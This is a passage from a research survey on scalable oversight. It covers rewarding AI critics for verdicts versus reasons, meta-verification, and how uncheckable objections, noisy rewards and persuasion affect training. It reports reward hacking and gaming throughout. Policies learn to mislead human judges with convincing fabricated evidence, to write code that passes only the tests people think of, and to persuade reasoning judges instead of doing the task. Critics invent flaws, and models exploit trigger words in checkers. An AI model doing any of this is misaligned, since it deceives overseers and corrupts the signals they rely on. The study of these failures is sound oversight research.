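If researchers already know whether each answer is sound, they can reward the critic without relying on the evaluator's opinion. The critic gives a verdict along with its objections, and earns a point if the verdict matches the known label. It can no longer do well by objecting to everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a critic that condemned every answer would be right 30% of the time, and the more selective critic 87% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for matching such labels, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing a judge of the correct verdict.

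The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of reward to train a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts gave a sample of these proofs a score s of 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, had to list any problems it found and predict the score. Its reward was

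R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the critic's predicted score and R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The list of problems doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a proof fails at step 12, so that s = 0. A critic that predicts 0 gets full reward whether it identified that failure or imagined an error at step 5. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, since the critic can get full reward on flawed proofs "while hallucinating non-existent issues". The critic is rewarded for predicting that the proof is flawed, which it may do from signs such as a hurried style or a suspiciously short argument, without finding the error.

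Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, made the same distinction between a right verdict and a right reason for AI oversight more generally. They point out that researchers have mostly measured whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects an answer, and much less often whether the judge found the real problem. A judge who rejects flawed answers for the wrong reasons may do well on a test and then fail on harder questions. Their collection of solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects includes expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong, so researchers can score the verdict and the reason separately. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave correct verdicts about as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but was worse at identifying the error.

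Later measurements suggest that right verdicts with wrong reasons are common. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 university-level mathematics proofs that experts had analysed step by step. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that agreed with the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on an inadequate reason. Across all the models, requiring the explanation to agree lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12 percentage points.

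The problem is probably worse when there are few possible verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that compare two responses, write a critique of each and choose the better one. A model that guesses is right half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and one smaller model did so in 44%. In one example, a model rightly preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but it did so because of the answer's structure and called both factually correct. The human critique said that the second contained historical errors. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it did not match what people had written, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that people missed.

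A verdict can also be wrong where a critic's reasons are right. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether somebody had inserted a bug into code. In the tenth of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Rewarding only verdicts could therefore miss useful objections as well as encourage empty ones.

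### Reviewing the reasons as well

Shao and colleagues responded by adding a second review, which they call *meta-verification*. Experts scored a set of the critic's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. An analysis gets 0 if every problem it reports is imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the reported problems are real and the analysis is otherwise accurate. The critic's reward became

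R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. If the meta-verifier judges correctly, a critic that predicts the right score for a flawed proof but cites only an imaginary error now earns 0 instead of 1. If it adds an imaginary error to a real one, it earns 0.5.

An analysis that reports no problems can also receive an R_meta of 1, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Missing an error lowers the critic's reward only through R_score. For a proof with a minor error, a critic that wrongly predicts a perfect score and reports nothing receives 0.5, while one that predicts the correct score based on an invented error receives 0. A critic that can't find the problem therefore gets a higher reward by reporting nothing than by inventing one. The penalty had the same effect when objections could be checked.

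After this change, the average quality score of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back for validation, and the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. It seems to have dropped many unsupported complaints without losing its ability to judge proofs. But the meta-verifier that measured the improvement had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier scored higher even though they were no more accurate.

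Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly by training one critic on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the first rejected 67% of the invalid ones and the second 72%, so rewarding reasons may have improved the verdicts too, though the difference is only a few proofs. Both critics accepted about 66% of valid proofs, compared with 76% for the model before training.

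*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends *DeepSeekMath-V2*'s approach to images, adding a meta-verification reward for models that look for mistakes in them. The best results came when the model drew a box around the mistake instead of explaining it in words. A box commits the critic to a definite location, which leaves less room for a vague but plausible complaint.

A model can learn to exploit any score for its reasons. Wang and colleagues gave their models extra reward when a critique resembled one written by a person. At first they measured the share of the human critique's points that the model covered, and the model learned to produce a great many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. They switched to a measure that also penalized unmatched points. In long training runs, the model then began repeating the same criticism, and the researchers had to instruct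 the grading model to check for repetition first.

All these repairs start from people who know what is wrong with the answer. In DeepSeek's case, experts scored both the proofs and the critic's analyses of them. Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling. They had the critic analyse each proof many times, had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a flaw, and gave the proof a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reported flaws. A proof with no confirmed flaws got full marks. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment. It assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is plausible for competition problems, whose solutions experts can follow. It doesn't help with an objection that the meta-verifier can't check either.

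Reviewing critiques without expert notes can be very unreliable. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and asked other models whether each was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 49%, which is no better than guessing. When the models could compare each critique with the main points of one written by a person, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but chance alone can't explain the weaker model's gain of 37 percentage points.

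Experts struggle too, especially when a bad argument reaches the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but misidentified its errors. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of these arguments, and the human experts did so for 26%. On a broader set, which included arguments for the wrong verdict, the figures were 77% and 60%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some apparent failures may reflect ambiguity about what counts as the error. Their disagreement also limits how far a developer can trust expert labels of a critic's reasons, even for programs that anyone can run.

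## What the criticised system learns from objections nobody can check

The evaluator's response to an objection also determines the policy's reward. Suppose an answer gets one point if the evaluator approves it and none if the evaluator rejects it, which happens only after the evaluator accepts an objection to it. When the evaluator can check objections, flawed answers usually get no point and sound ones usually get one, so the policy learns to write sound answers.

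When objections are uncheckable, say the evaluator accepts a share r of them, and the critic raises one against a share d of the answers that have a deep flaw and a share s of the sound ones. An answer loses its point only if the critic objects and the evaluator accepts the objection, so the average rewards are:

flawed answer: 1 − rd

sound answer: 1 − rs

The sound answer earns r(d − s) more. The evaluator can change r, but the difference between d and s depends on the critic.

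### Ignoring, believing and half-believing the critic

An evaluator who ignores every uncheckable objection sets r to 0, and both answers earn 1. The policy still loses points for flaws the evaluator can confirm, so a worse answer can earn more than a better one. A proof with a fatal gap in a specialist lemma earns full marks, while a proof with an obvious but easily fixed sign error earns nothing. The policy learns to correct only the errors the evaluator can confirm.

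If the evaluator believes every objection, r is 1 and the critic has a veto. Suppose the critic objects to 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. Flawed answers then earn 0.2 on average and sound ones 0.9, and this difference of 0.7 is the largest the evaluator can get from this critic. But a critic rewarded for accepted objections tends to object to everything, and then no answer earns anything.

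Most evaluators will do something in between. Suppose two proofs look alike, one of them has a deep flaw, and the evaluator rejects an answer after 60% of objections. The same critic objects to 80% of deeply flawed proofs and 10% of sound ones, so the flawed proof earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52 on average and the sound one earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94. The table shows how these averages change as the critic objects to a larger share of sound answers.

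| Sound answers the critic objects to | Reward for sound answer | Reward for flawed answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

The flawed proof receives the same reward in every row, while the sound proof's reward falls toward it. The difference becomes hard to detect long before it reaches zero, because each verdict gives either full reward or none. In the first row, the difference is twice its standard error after the evaluator has judged about seven proofs of each kind. In the 70% row, the evaluator has to judge about 550 of each kind to reach the same ratio.

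In the last row, any small visible advantage determines which proof the policy learns to write. A flawed proof may well have such an advantage, since it can skip the hard step and be shorter, or claim a more general theorem. If this advantage adds 0.05 to its average reward, the flawed proof gets a higher reward than a sound one once the critic objects to over 72% of sound answers.

The evaluator can't restore the difference by trusting the critic more or less, since r(d − s) is zero for every r when d and s are equal. An evaluator who noticed that the critic had become uninformative would do best to ignore it, but deep flaws would then go unpunished.

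### Rejection as noise

Uncheckable objections also affect what the policy learns about qualities the evaluator can check. Suppose careful programs pass their tests 90% of the time and careless ones 50%, and the evaluator rejects every program that fails. The critic then raises an uncheckable objection to 80% of the remaining programs of both kinds, and the evaluator accepts 60% of these objections, so 48% of the programs that passed lose their reward of 1. The average reward is now 0.47 for careful programs and 0.26 for careless ones, and the difference between them has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.21. Because careful programs still earn more, the policy still learns to be careful, but more slowly.

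Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, give the general rule. Random errors multiply the difference in average reward by

J = 1 − (share of bad answers approved) − (share of good answers rejected)

For the programs, J is 1 − 0 − 0.48 = 0.52, and 0.52 × 0.40 gives the difference of 0.21. For the two proofs, J is the difference in the table. The policy learns to prefer good answers when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and learns to prefer bad answers when J is negative.

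Models can learn despite a surprising amount of such noise. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4, and the rule predicts only slower learning. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can also mean a worse final model. In another set-up, which combined such a budget with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

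A rising score is also weak evidence that the rewards were informative. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model specialised in mathematics that gained 21 points on the same benchmark from rewards assigned at random. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model's training data already included many of the benchmark's problems.

The rule applies only if the mistaken rejections don't depend on an answer's other features. This may be nearly true when a critic attacks every answer in much the same way, which may explain why solutions can keep improving in training even as spurious critiques lead a judge to reject more of the correct ones.

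### Rejection that follows how an answer looks

A critic that can object to anything will probably still find some answers easier to attack. A proof that spells out every assumption gives it more to object to than one that says "by a standard argument". Suppose the critic objects to 80% of explicit proofs and 20% of vague ones, whether or not they are sound, and the evaluator accepts 60% of the objections. Explicit proofs then get an average reward of 0.52 and vague ones 0.88, so a sound, explicit proof gets 0.36 less on average than a flawed, vague one. The policy learns to be vague, and more training data doesn't help because the error consistently favours vague proofs.

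If the policy can reply to the critic, it also gains from writing answers that are easy to defend. A familiar method is easier to defend because replies to the usual complaints already exist, so the policy may lose the argument when it uses an unfamiliar method, even if that method is the right one for the problem.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes of this kind in a program that checked sums with decimals. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models first dropped the formatting and then learned to do the sums about as well as with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi report that a model learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected correct answers in English. Dropping the formatting did little lasting harm because a sum is just as correct without it. But a policy that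 stops stating its assumptions to avoid objections makes its real errors harder to find.

A policy can also avoid objections by attempting less. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* trained a language model to play a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model gives a one-word clue that should lead its partner to as many "good" words as possible before the partner guesses a "bad" one. It also lists the good words it is aiming at. In one version of the training, a critic could object that the partner would guess some bad word before one of those listed. Under the first reward scheme tried, the model earned one point for each listed word if the evaluator approved the whole list, and nothing otherwise. The model learned to aim at only one word.

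The same caution also raises the system's average score when the evaluator cannot check objections. If each claim in an answer has a 60% chance of drawing an objection that the evaluator accepts, an answer with one claim survives 40% of the time and an answer with two survives 16%. At one point per claim, the first scores 0.40 on average and the second 0.32, even if all the claims are true.

The researchers then redesigned the reward to remove the incentive for short lists. The model they trained with the critic learned to list either six words, the maximum, or none. The researchers suggest that a longer list made the critic less likely to hit on a correct objection by chance, and that the model got more reward by listing nothing when it couldn't find a six-word clue.

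### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

An evaluator who dismisses a genuine objection approves a bad answer, while one who believes a fabricated objection may reject a good one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that the first mistake is worse for training because it teaches the policy to accept flawed reasoning, while the second only withholds a reward.

If that is right, evaluators should be slow to believe objections they can't check. They can at least choose which mistake to make more often. When the critic objects to 80% of both flawed and sound answers, an evaluator who accepts a fifth of the objections approves 84% of flawed answers and rejects 16% of sound ones. An evaluator who accepts four fifths approves 36% of flawed answers and rejects 64% of sound ones. The two error rates add up to 100% in both cases, so J is zero and reducing one error always increases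 the other.

Experiments with random errors support the claim only weakly. Gupta and Joshi compared two conditions, both with J at 0.3. A code-writing model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong approvals and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. Most of the drop occurred whichever kind of error was more common.

The difference is much larger when the policy can learn to trigger the approvals. Egashira and colleagues had their checker approve any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answers and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the output instead of working out the sum. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% with "python", 64.3% with "Certainly" and 85.6% with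 an accurate checker. The initial rate of wrong approvals did not predict how badly training would go.

But policies don't exploit every such weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code models trained on tests that let some wrong programs through. These errors always favoured the policy and stayed the same throughout training, so they could not average out as random errors would. Yet the amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat, and the models improved.

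Wrong approvals also seem to be worse in the Codenames experiment. Without a critic, the model reached 3.29 good words per clue when the evaluator counted correctly. It reached 3.06 with an evaluator that skipped some good words, and so scored clues too low, and 2.78 with one that skipped some bad words, and so scored them too high. When the researchers added a reward for fooling the evaluator, the last two figures fell to 2.71 and 1.73. However, the two flawed evaluators differed in accuracy, since the first skipped two of six good words and the second skipped two of four bad ones.

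If the evaluator rejects a sound answer and approves a flawed one to the same question, group relative policy optimisation not only withholds a reward from the sound answer but also makes the system less likely to give it again.

Whether wrong approvals or wrong rejections do more to obscure the signal also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers to hard questions are sound. An evaluator who wrongly approves 10% of the flawed answers rewards 95 of them along with the 50 sound ones. One who wrongly rejects 10% of the sound answers rewards 45 sound answers and no flawed ones. Wrong rejections obscure the signal more on easy questions. If 950 of 1,000 answers are sound, an evaluator who wrongly rejects 10% of them rejects 95 sound answers along with the 50 flawed ones.

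### Policies trained to satisfy fallible judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with people. The experiment had no critic, so it shows what a policy can learn when its judges miss flaws. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. People judged each model's work from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

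For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programs for passing the two simplest tests available, which stood in for the kind of tests people write.

| Source of the training reward | Wrong answers people approved | Mistaken verdicts overall | Rise in approval |
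|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions: general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The judges had not become careless, since programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the later programs, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

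Training changed the kind of mistake the human evaluators faced. The untrained model also made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's inventions looked convincing. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and avoided the out-of-range errors that people tended to look for first. One of its programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's version, yet it passed every test its human judge thought to write.

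When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less, so the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was probably responsible. The models were small by current standards. People also had only three or ten minutes, and with more time they could have confirmed many of the errors by reading the passage or running the code.

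AI judges that reason before scoring have their own weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, the best of each kind agreed with the standard about equally well. The researchers then trained policies against these judges, and most ended with nearly the highest possible score from the judge used in their training.

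Policies trained with the judges that scored straight away eventually got lower scores from the standard, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Scores for the policies trained with the reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly, so anyone looking only at the scores would have called that training a success.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it had consistently avoided the task and written text that persuaded the judge it deserved high marks. This tactic also worked on the judge used as the standard, even after the researchers changed that judge's instructions to guard against it. It worked on GPT-4.1 too, the judge in a separate benchmark, where the policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

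Researchers often look for reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. The comparison can reveal only errors that the stronger judge detects, because a trick that fools both judges raises both scores.

### Adding a critic to the selection

A critic is supposed to reduce the reward for such tricks. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this using best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes several solutions and a procedure keeps the one a judge scores highest. Selection creates some of the same pressure as training without changing the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, puzzle and formal proof questions, and 50 critiques of each solution. Weaker models acted as judges.

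On the coding questions, as the number of candidates grew, the solutions the judge scored highest were correct less often, even though the judge's confidence in them rose. When the judge read a critique before scoring, its confidence fell and the chosen solutions were correct more often. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

The critic had instructions to attack every solution and never concede, so d and s were both 1. It would contribute nothing if the judge believed its objections to right and wrong solutions equally often. The gain on the coding questions therefore suggests that the judge found objections more convincing when the program was wrong. The researchers note that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average for the policy to improve.

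Choosing the most damaging of several critiques made no significant further difference overall, but it changed the results on individual questions. One solution used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. After a critique that failed to find a counterexample, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A second critique claimed that, for a walk starting in the middle of three points in a row, the formula gives 6 when the correct value is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

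The solution was wrong, but so was the critique's figure. The walk takes one step to reach an end and on average four more to reach the other, so the correct value is 5. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a precise number that a short calculation would have refuted. On another coding question, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and choosing the most damaging one made the selected solutions less accurate.

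A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over the extra critiques worked much better in most settings than searching for the most damaging critique. This would be expected if much of the error was noise, since averaging removes random variation in the scores but not shared bias. The experiment covered few questions, and selecting critiques one question at a time cannot discover a trick that works on all of them, whereas the policy trained by Liu and colleagues did discover one.

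The Codenames experiment tested whether a critic could compensate for two different weaknesses in an evaluator. The first evaluator overlooked some bad words. The critic solved this problem completely, because the evaluator only had to judge the words the critic pointed out. The policy reached 2.95 good words per clue, the same as with a flawless evaluator and the same critic. The second evaluator looked at every word but underrated the danger of some bad ones. With this evaluator, the policy reached only 2.60, and the evaluator's verdicts were right 72% of the time instead of 91%. Its bias made it dismiss genuine objections. The experiment did not include an evaluator that believed fabricated ones.

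### Where the remaining errors gather

When an evaluator catches some errors more easily than others, training against that evaluator changes the mix of errors that remain. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI agents that do AI safety research. They argue that training on human approval leaves errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents don't intend to hide anything.

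A policy trained on reviewers' judgments could quickly shift toward errors they rarely catch. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones, and the policy starts out making both equally often. After one round of review, 20 of every 100 easy errors and 90 of every 100 hard ones remain, so 82% of the remaining errors are hard. If the policy learns to make errors in that proportion and the reviewers judge it again, the share rises to 95%. Once the policy makes errors in that new proportion, reviewers working just as carefully would catch about 13% of them, down from 45% at the start.

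The policy may make fewer errors in total by then, so its work could be better as well as harder to check. But a clean review would be weaker evidence that a piece of work had no errors. A critic would slow this shift if it reported hard-to-find errors that reviewers could then confirm.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without measurements, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI training optimises for it more strongly. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before later results exposed the mistake.

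## When persuasion goes with accuracy and when it replaces it

A critic can become more persuasive by finding real flaws and explaining them well, or by learning to make any complaint sound convincing. The argument that training favours the second when evaluators can't check objections has three premises:

1. Training makes a feature of objections more common if the feature raises their acceptance probability.
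2. If an objection is uncheckable, being true doesn't raise its acceptance probability.
3. Some features of presentation, such as length or flattery, do raise it.

If all three hold, training spreads the persuasive features and does nothing to keep objections true.

In a simplified form of training, each round reproduces objections in proportion to how often the evaluator accepts them. Half of the critic's objections initially sound confident, and the evaluator accepts 70% of these and 50% of the hesitant ones. Each round multiplies the odds that an objection sounds confident by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, so after ten rounds about 97% of them do. If confidence was equally common among genuine and fabricated objections at the start, the share of genuine ones stays the same. Selecting for confidence by itself therefore favors neither genuine nor fabricated objections. Accuracy falls because inventing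 flaws also brings the critic more reward than searching honestly for real ones.

Good evidence supports the third premise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for opposing answers before a judge, often another language model. When they varied the arguments from 100 to 300 words, the longer ones won more often, and judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Judges also sometimes accepted quotations they had been instructed not to trust.

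Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, analysed 3,563 conversations in which a model or a person tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer to a reasoning question. Flattery was more strongly associated with success than any other tactic. Persuaders who flattered in their first message had about two and a half times the odds of succeeding, after the researchers adjusted for what the other person had written first. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned persuaders to flatter or not.

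### Persuasive features that go with truth

Persuasion might still go with accuracy if true objections more often have the features that convince evaluators. Someone who has found a real gap in a proof can usually point to a line and work through an example, which may be difficult if they invented the gap.

Suppose half of a critic's objections are genuine, and 60% of the genuine ones and 30% of the fabricated ones include a worked example. The evaluator can't follow the examples, but accepts 70% of objections that have one and 50% of those that don't. Under the same simplified training, the share of genuine objections rises from a half to two thirds. The share stops rising there because nearly every objection now includes an example, so the evaluator's preference for examples no longer favors genuine objections.

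Even that gain lasts only as long as the critic can't give invented flaws the same feature. If it learns to attach a plausible but meaningless example to every invented flaw, the whole gain disappears. A counterexample that the evaluator can run is much harder to fake, because running it shows whether it breaks the program.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, models used mathematics and appeals to general principles more often when they were defending a true answer. But neither feature significantly predicted successful persuasion once the researchers controlled for whether the answer was true. Misleading statements did predict it, although the people and models labelling the conversations often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

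### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

A more direct challenge to the second premise is that a false claim may be harder to defend than a true one, because invented details can contradict each other or something the listener knows. The original 2018 proposal for debate between AI systems relied on this assumption. Truth gives no advantage when two objections are strictly indistinguishable, so the challenge depends on few uncheckable objections being indistinguishable in practice. An evaluator who can't settle a claim may still notice that its defender is struggling to defend it.

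Jones and colleagues tested this with questions that had two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 of them and rated their confidence. They then discussed five with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to defend, whether or not it was true. The table gives the share of disagreements in which the adviser persuaded the participant.

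| Adviser and setting | Defending a true answer | Defending a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model, participant unsure | 76% | 82% |
| Model, participant confident | 78% | 63% |
| Person, participant confident | 65% | 33% |
| Model, participant confident, never told the right answers | 81% | 48% |
| Model giving only a one-line recommendation, same conditions | 25% | 32% |

When participants were unsure, being right gave the model no advantage. When they were confident, being right helped human advisers a great deal and the model less. The model's 15-point advantage from being right could be due to chance, and so could the difference between its advantage and the human advisers'. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a more skilled arguer depends less on being right.

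The last two rows suggest that any advantage comes from the discussion, since the true answers were no more appealing when the model only recommended them. But each adviser in those rows was either always right or always wrong in the conversations counted, and the advantage grew from one conversation to the next. In the first conversation it was 65% against 59%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

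Evaluators who face an objection they can't check are usually more like the unsure participants. They know too little about the disputed step to have a firm view that a false claim would contradict. Participants could at least try to work out the answer, which someone reading about a gap in a 900-page proof often can't do.

### When a listener can verify the claim

Economists have studied the same problem using a seller who knows more than the buyer. Grossman (1981) considered such a seller in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The seller may stay silent or be vague but can't lie, because anyone can verify the statement after the sale.

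In Grossman's example, the seller has a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since one with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and does best to state the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it, provided the buyer can detect when something is missing.

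A critic of computer code can be in the same position as the seller. When it claims that a program crashes, it can attach an input that causes the crash, and the evaluator can run the program on that input. If the critic attaches no input, the evaluator should suspect that it has none, just as the seller's silence counts against the apples. The surest way to persuade the evaluator is therefore to find a real flaw and demonstrate it.

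The result holds only under two conditions that critics often fail to meet. First, the buyer must know that the seller has the information. A critic may have good reason to suspect a bug without having found an input that triggers it, so an evaluator who always took a missing input as proof that the critic invented the bug would dismiss some true warnings.

The second condition is that explaining and verifying the claim takes almost no effort. Grossman gave the example of a doctor for whom this fails, because explaining a contribution to the study of ulcers might require giving the patient four years of medical training first. Saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" would take much less effort, but the patient couldn't easily verify it. Similarly, when a critic reports a deep gap in a specialist proof, the evaluator can't follow a full explanation or test a bare assertion.

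### When nobody can verify the claim

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model's equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium conveys more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

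The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) work through a simple version that can be applied to a critic. Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The evaluator aims to deduct that amount from the answer's score, while the critic does best if the deduction is 0.1 higher. The critic can't credibly report the exact severity, because it would gain by exaggerating.

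The critic can convey at most whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The evaluator then deducts 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the critic's ideal deduction is 0.4, which is equally far from both. The critic does better by reporting a small flaw when the severity is below 0.3 and a large one when it is above, so it reports the range truthfully. If the critic's ideal deduction were 0.25 or more above the true severity, the evaluator could learn nothing from its reports.

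A critic rewarded only for rejected answers is worse off still, because it gains from rejection whether or not the answer is sound. Suppose the words "fatal gap" led to rejection more often than "possible gap". The critic would then do best by writing "fatal gap" about every answer, and the words would stop carrying information. The same reasoning applies to any other wording. Wolitzky gives the general result: if the sender always prefers the same one of two decisions, every equilibrium is uninformative.

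An exception arises when the sender can compare two things. In an example from the notes, a seller has two goods and a customer will buy at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so they have no reason to lie about which good is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also leaves the customer better off.

By analogy, a critic that earns a point if the evaluator rejects either of two answers could credibly name the worse one. But Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because any slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says. A critic would have such a preference if it found one answer easier to attack convincingly.

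In these models the receiver understands the sender's incentives and discounts the message accordingly, so at worst the receiver learns nothing. Real evaluators can do worse. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, each participant had four conversations with a model that was either always right or always wrong, and then the model argued against the correct answer the participant was most confident in. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously reliable model 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance, so there was no sign that these participants had learned to distrust a model that had misled them four times in a row.

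Evaluators who cannot check a critic's objections are like the second group. Nobody tells them afterwards which objections were genuine, so they may keep believing a critic that is no longer informative, and training can keep rewarding the critic for persuading them.

### Honest habits as a cost of lying

The first premise depends on the critic adopting whatever increases acceptance. But developers normally start from a model they have already trained to be honest, and they often penalise it for moving far from that starting point. Khan and colleagues saw honest habits persist in models instructed to defend a wrong answer. The models often conceded, and the researchers had to revise their prompts to make them argue.

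*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) offers a way to think about how far such habits can help. It adds to the cheap-talk model a cost of lying that rises with the size of the lie. The cost might come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. When it is very high, senders come close to telling the truth. As it falls toward zero, their messages reveal less, and if the sender's and receiver's interests differ enough, the messages end up revealing nothing.

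In intermediate cases, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it, which puts an honest sender at a disadvantage. If evaluators expect exaggeration, they will read a critic's accurate report of a moderate flaw as a report of a minor one. The critic then has to overstate the flaw for the evaluator to judge its severity correctly.

Kartik treats the cost of lying as fixed, but further training can change a model's habit of honesty. If inventing an objection is rewarded more than staying silent, each round of training weakens that habit. Starting with an honest model therefore delays the outcome that the selection argument predicts. It can prevent that outcome only if training stops early enough, or if something other than the evaluator's approval keeps rewarding honesty.

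### Experiments where persuasion served accuracy

In two experiments from 2024, models that became better at persuading a judge also made the judge more accurate. Both used questions about short stories that the arguing models could read and the judge could not. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

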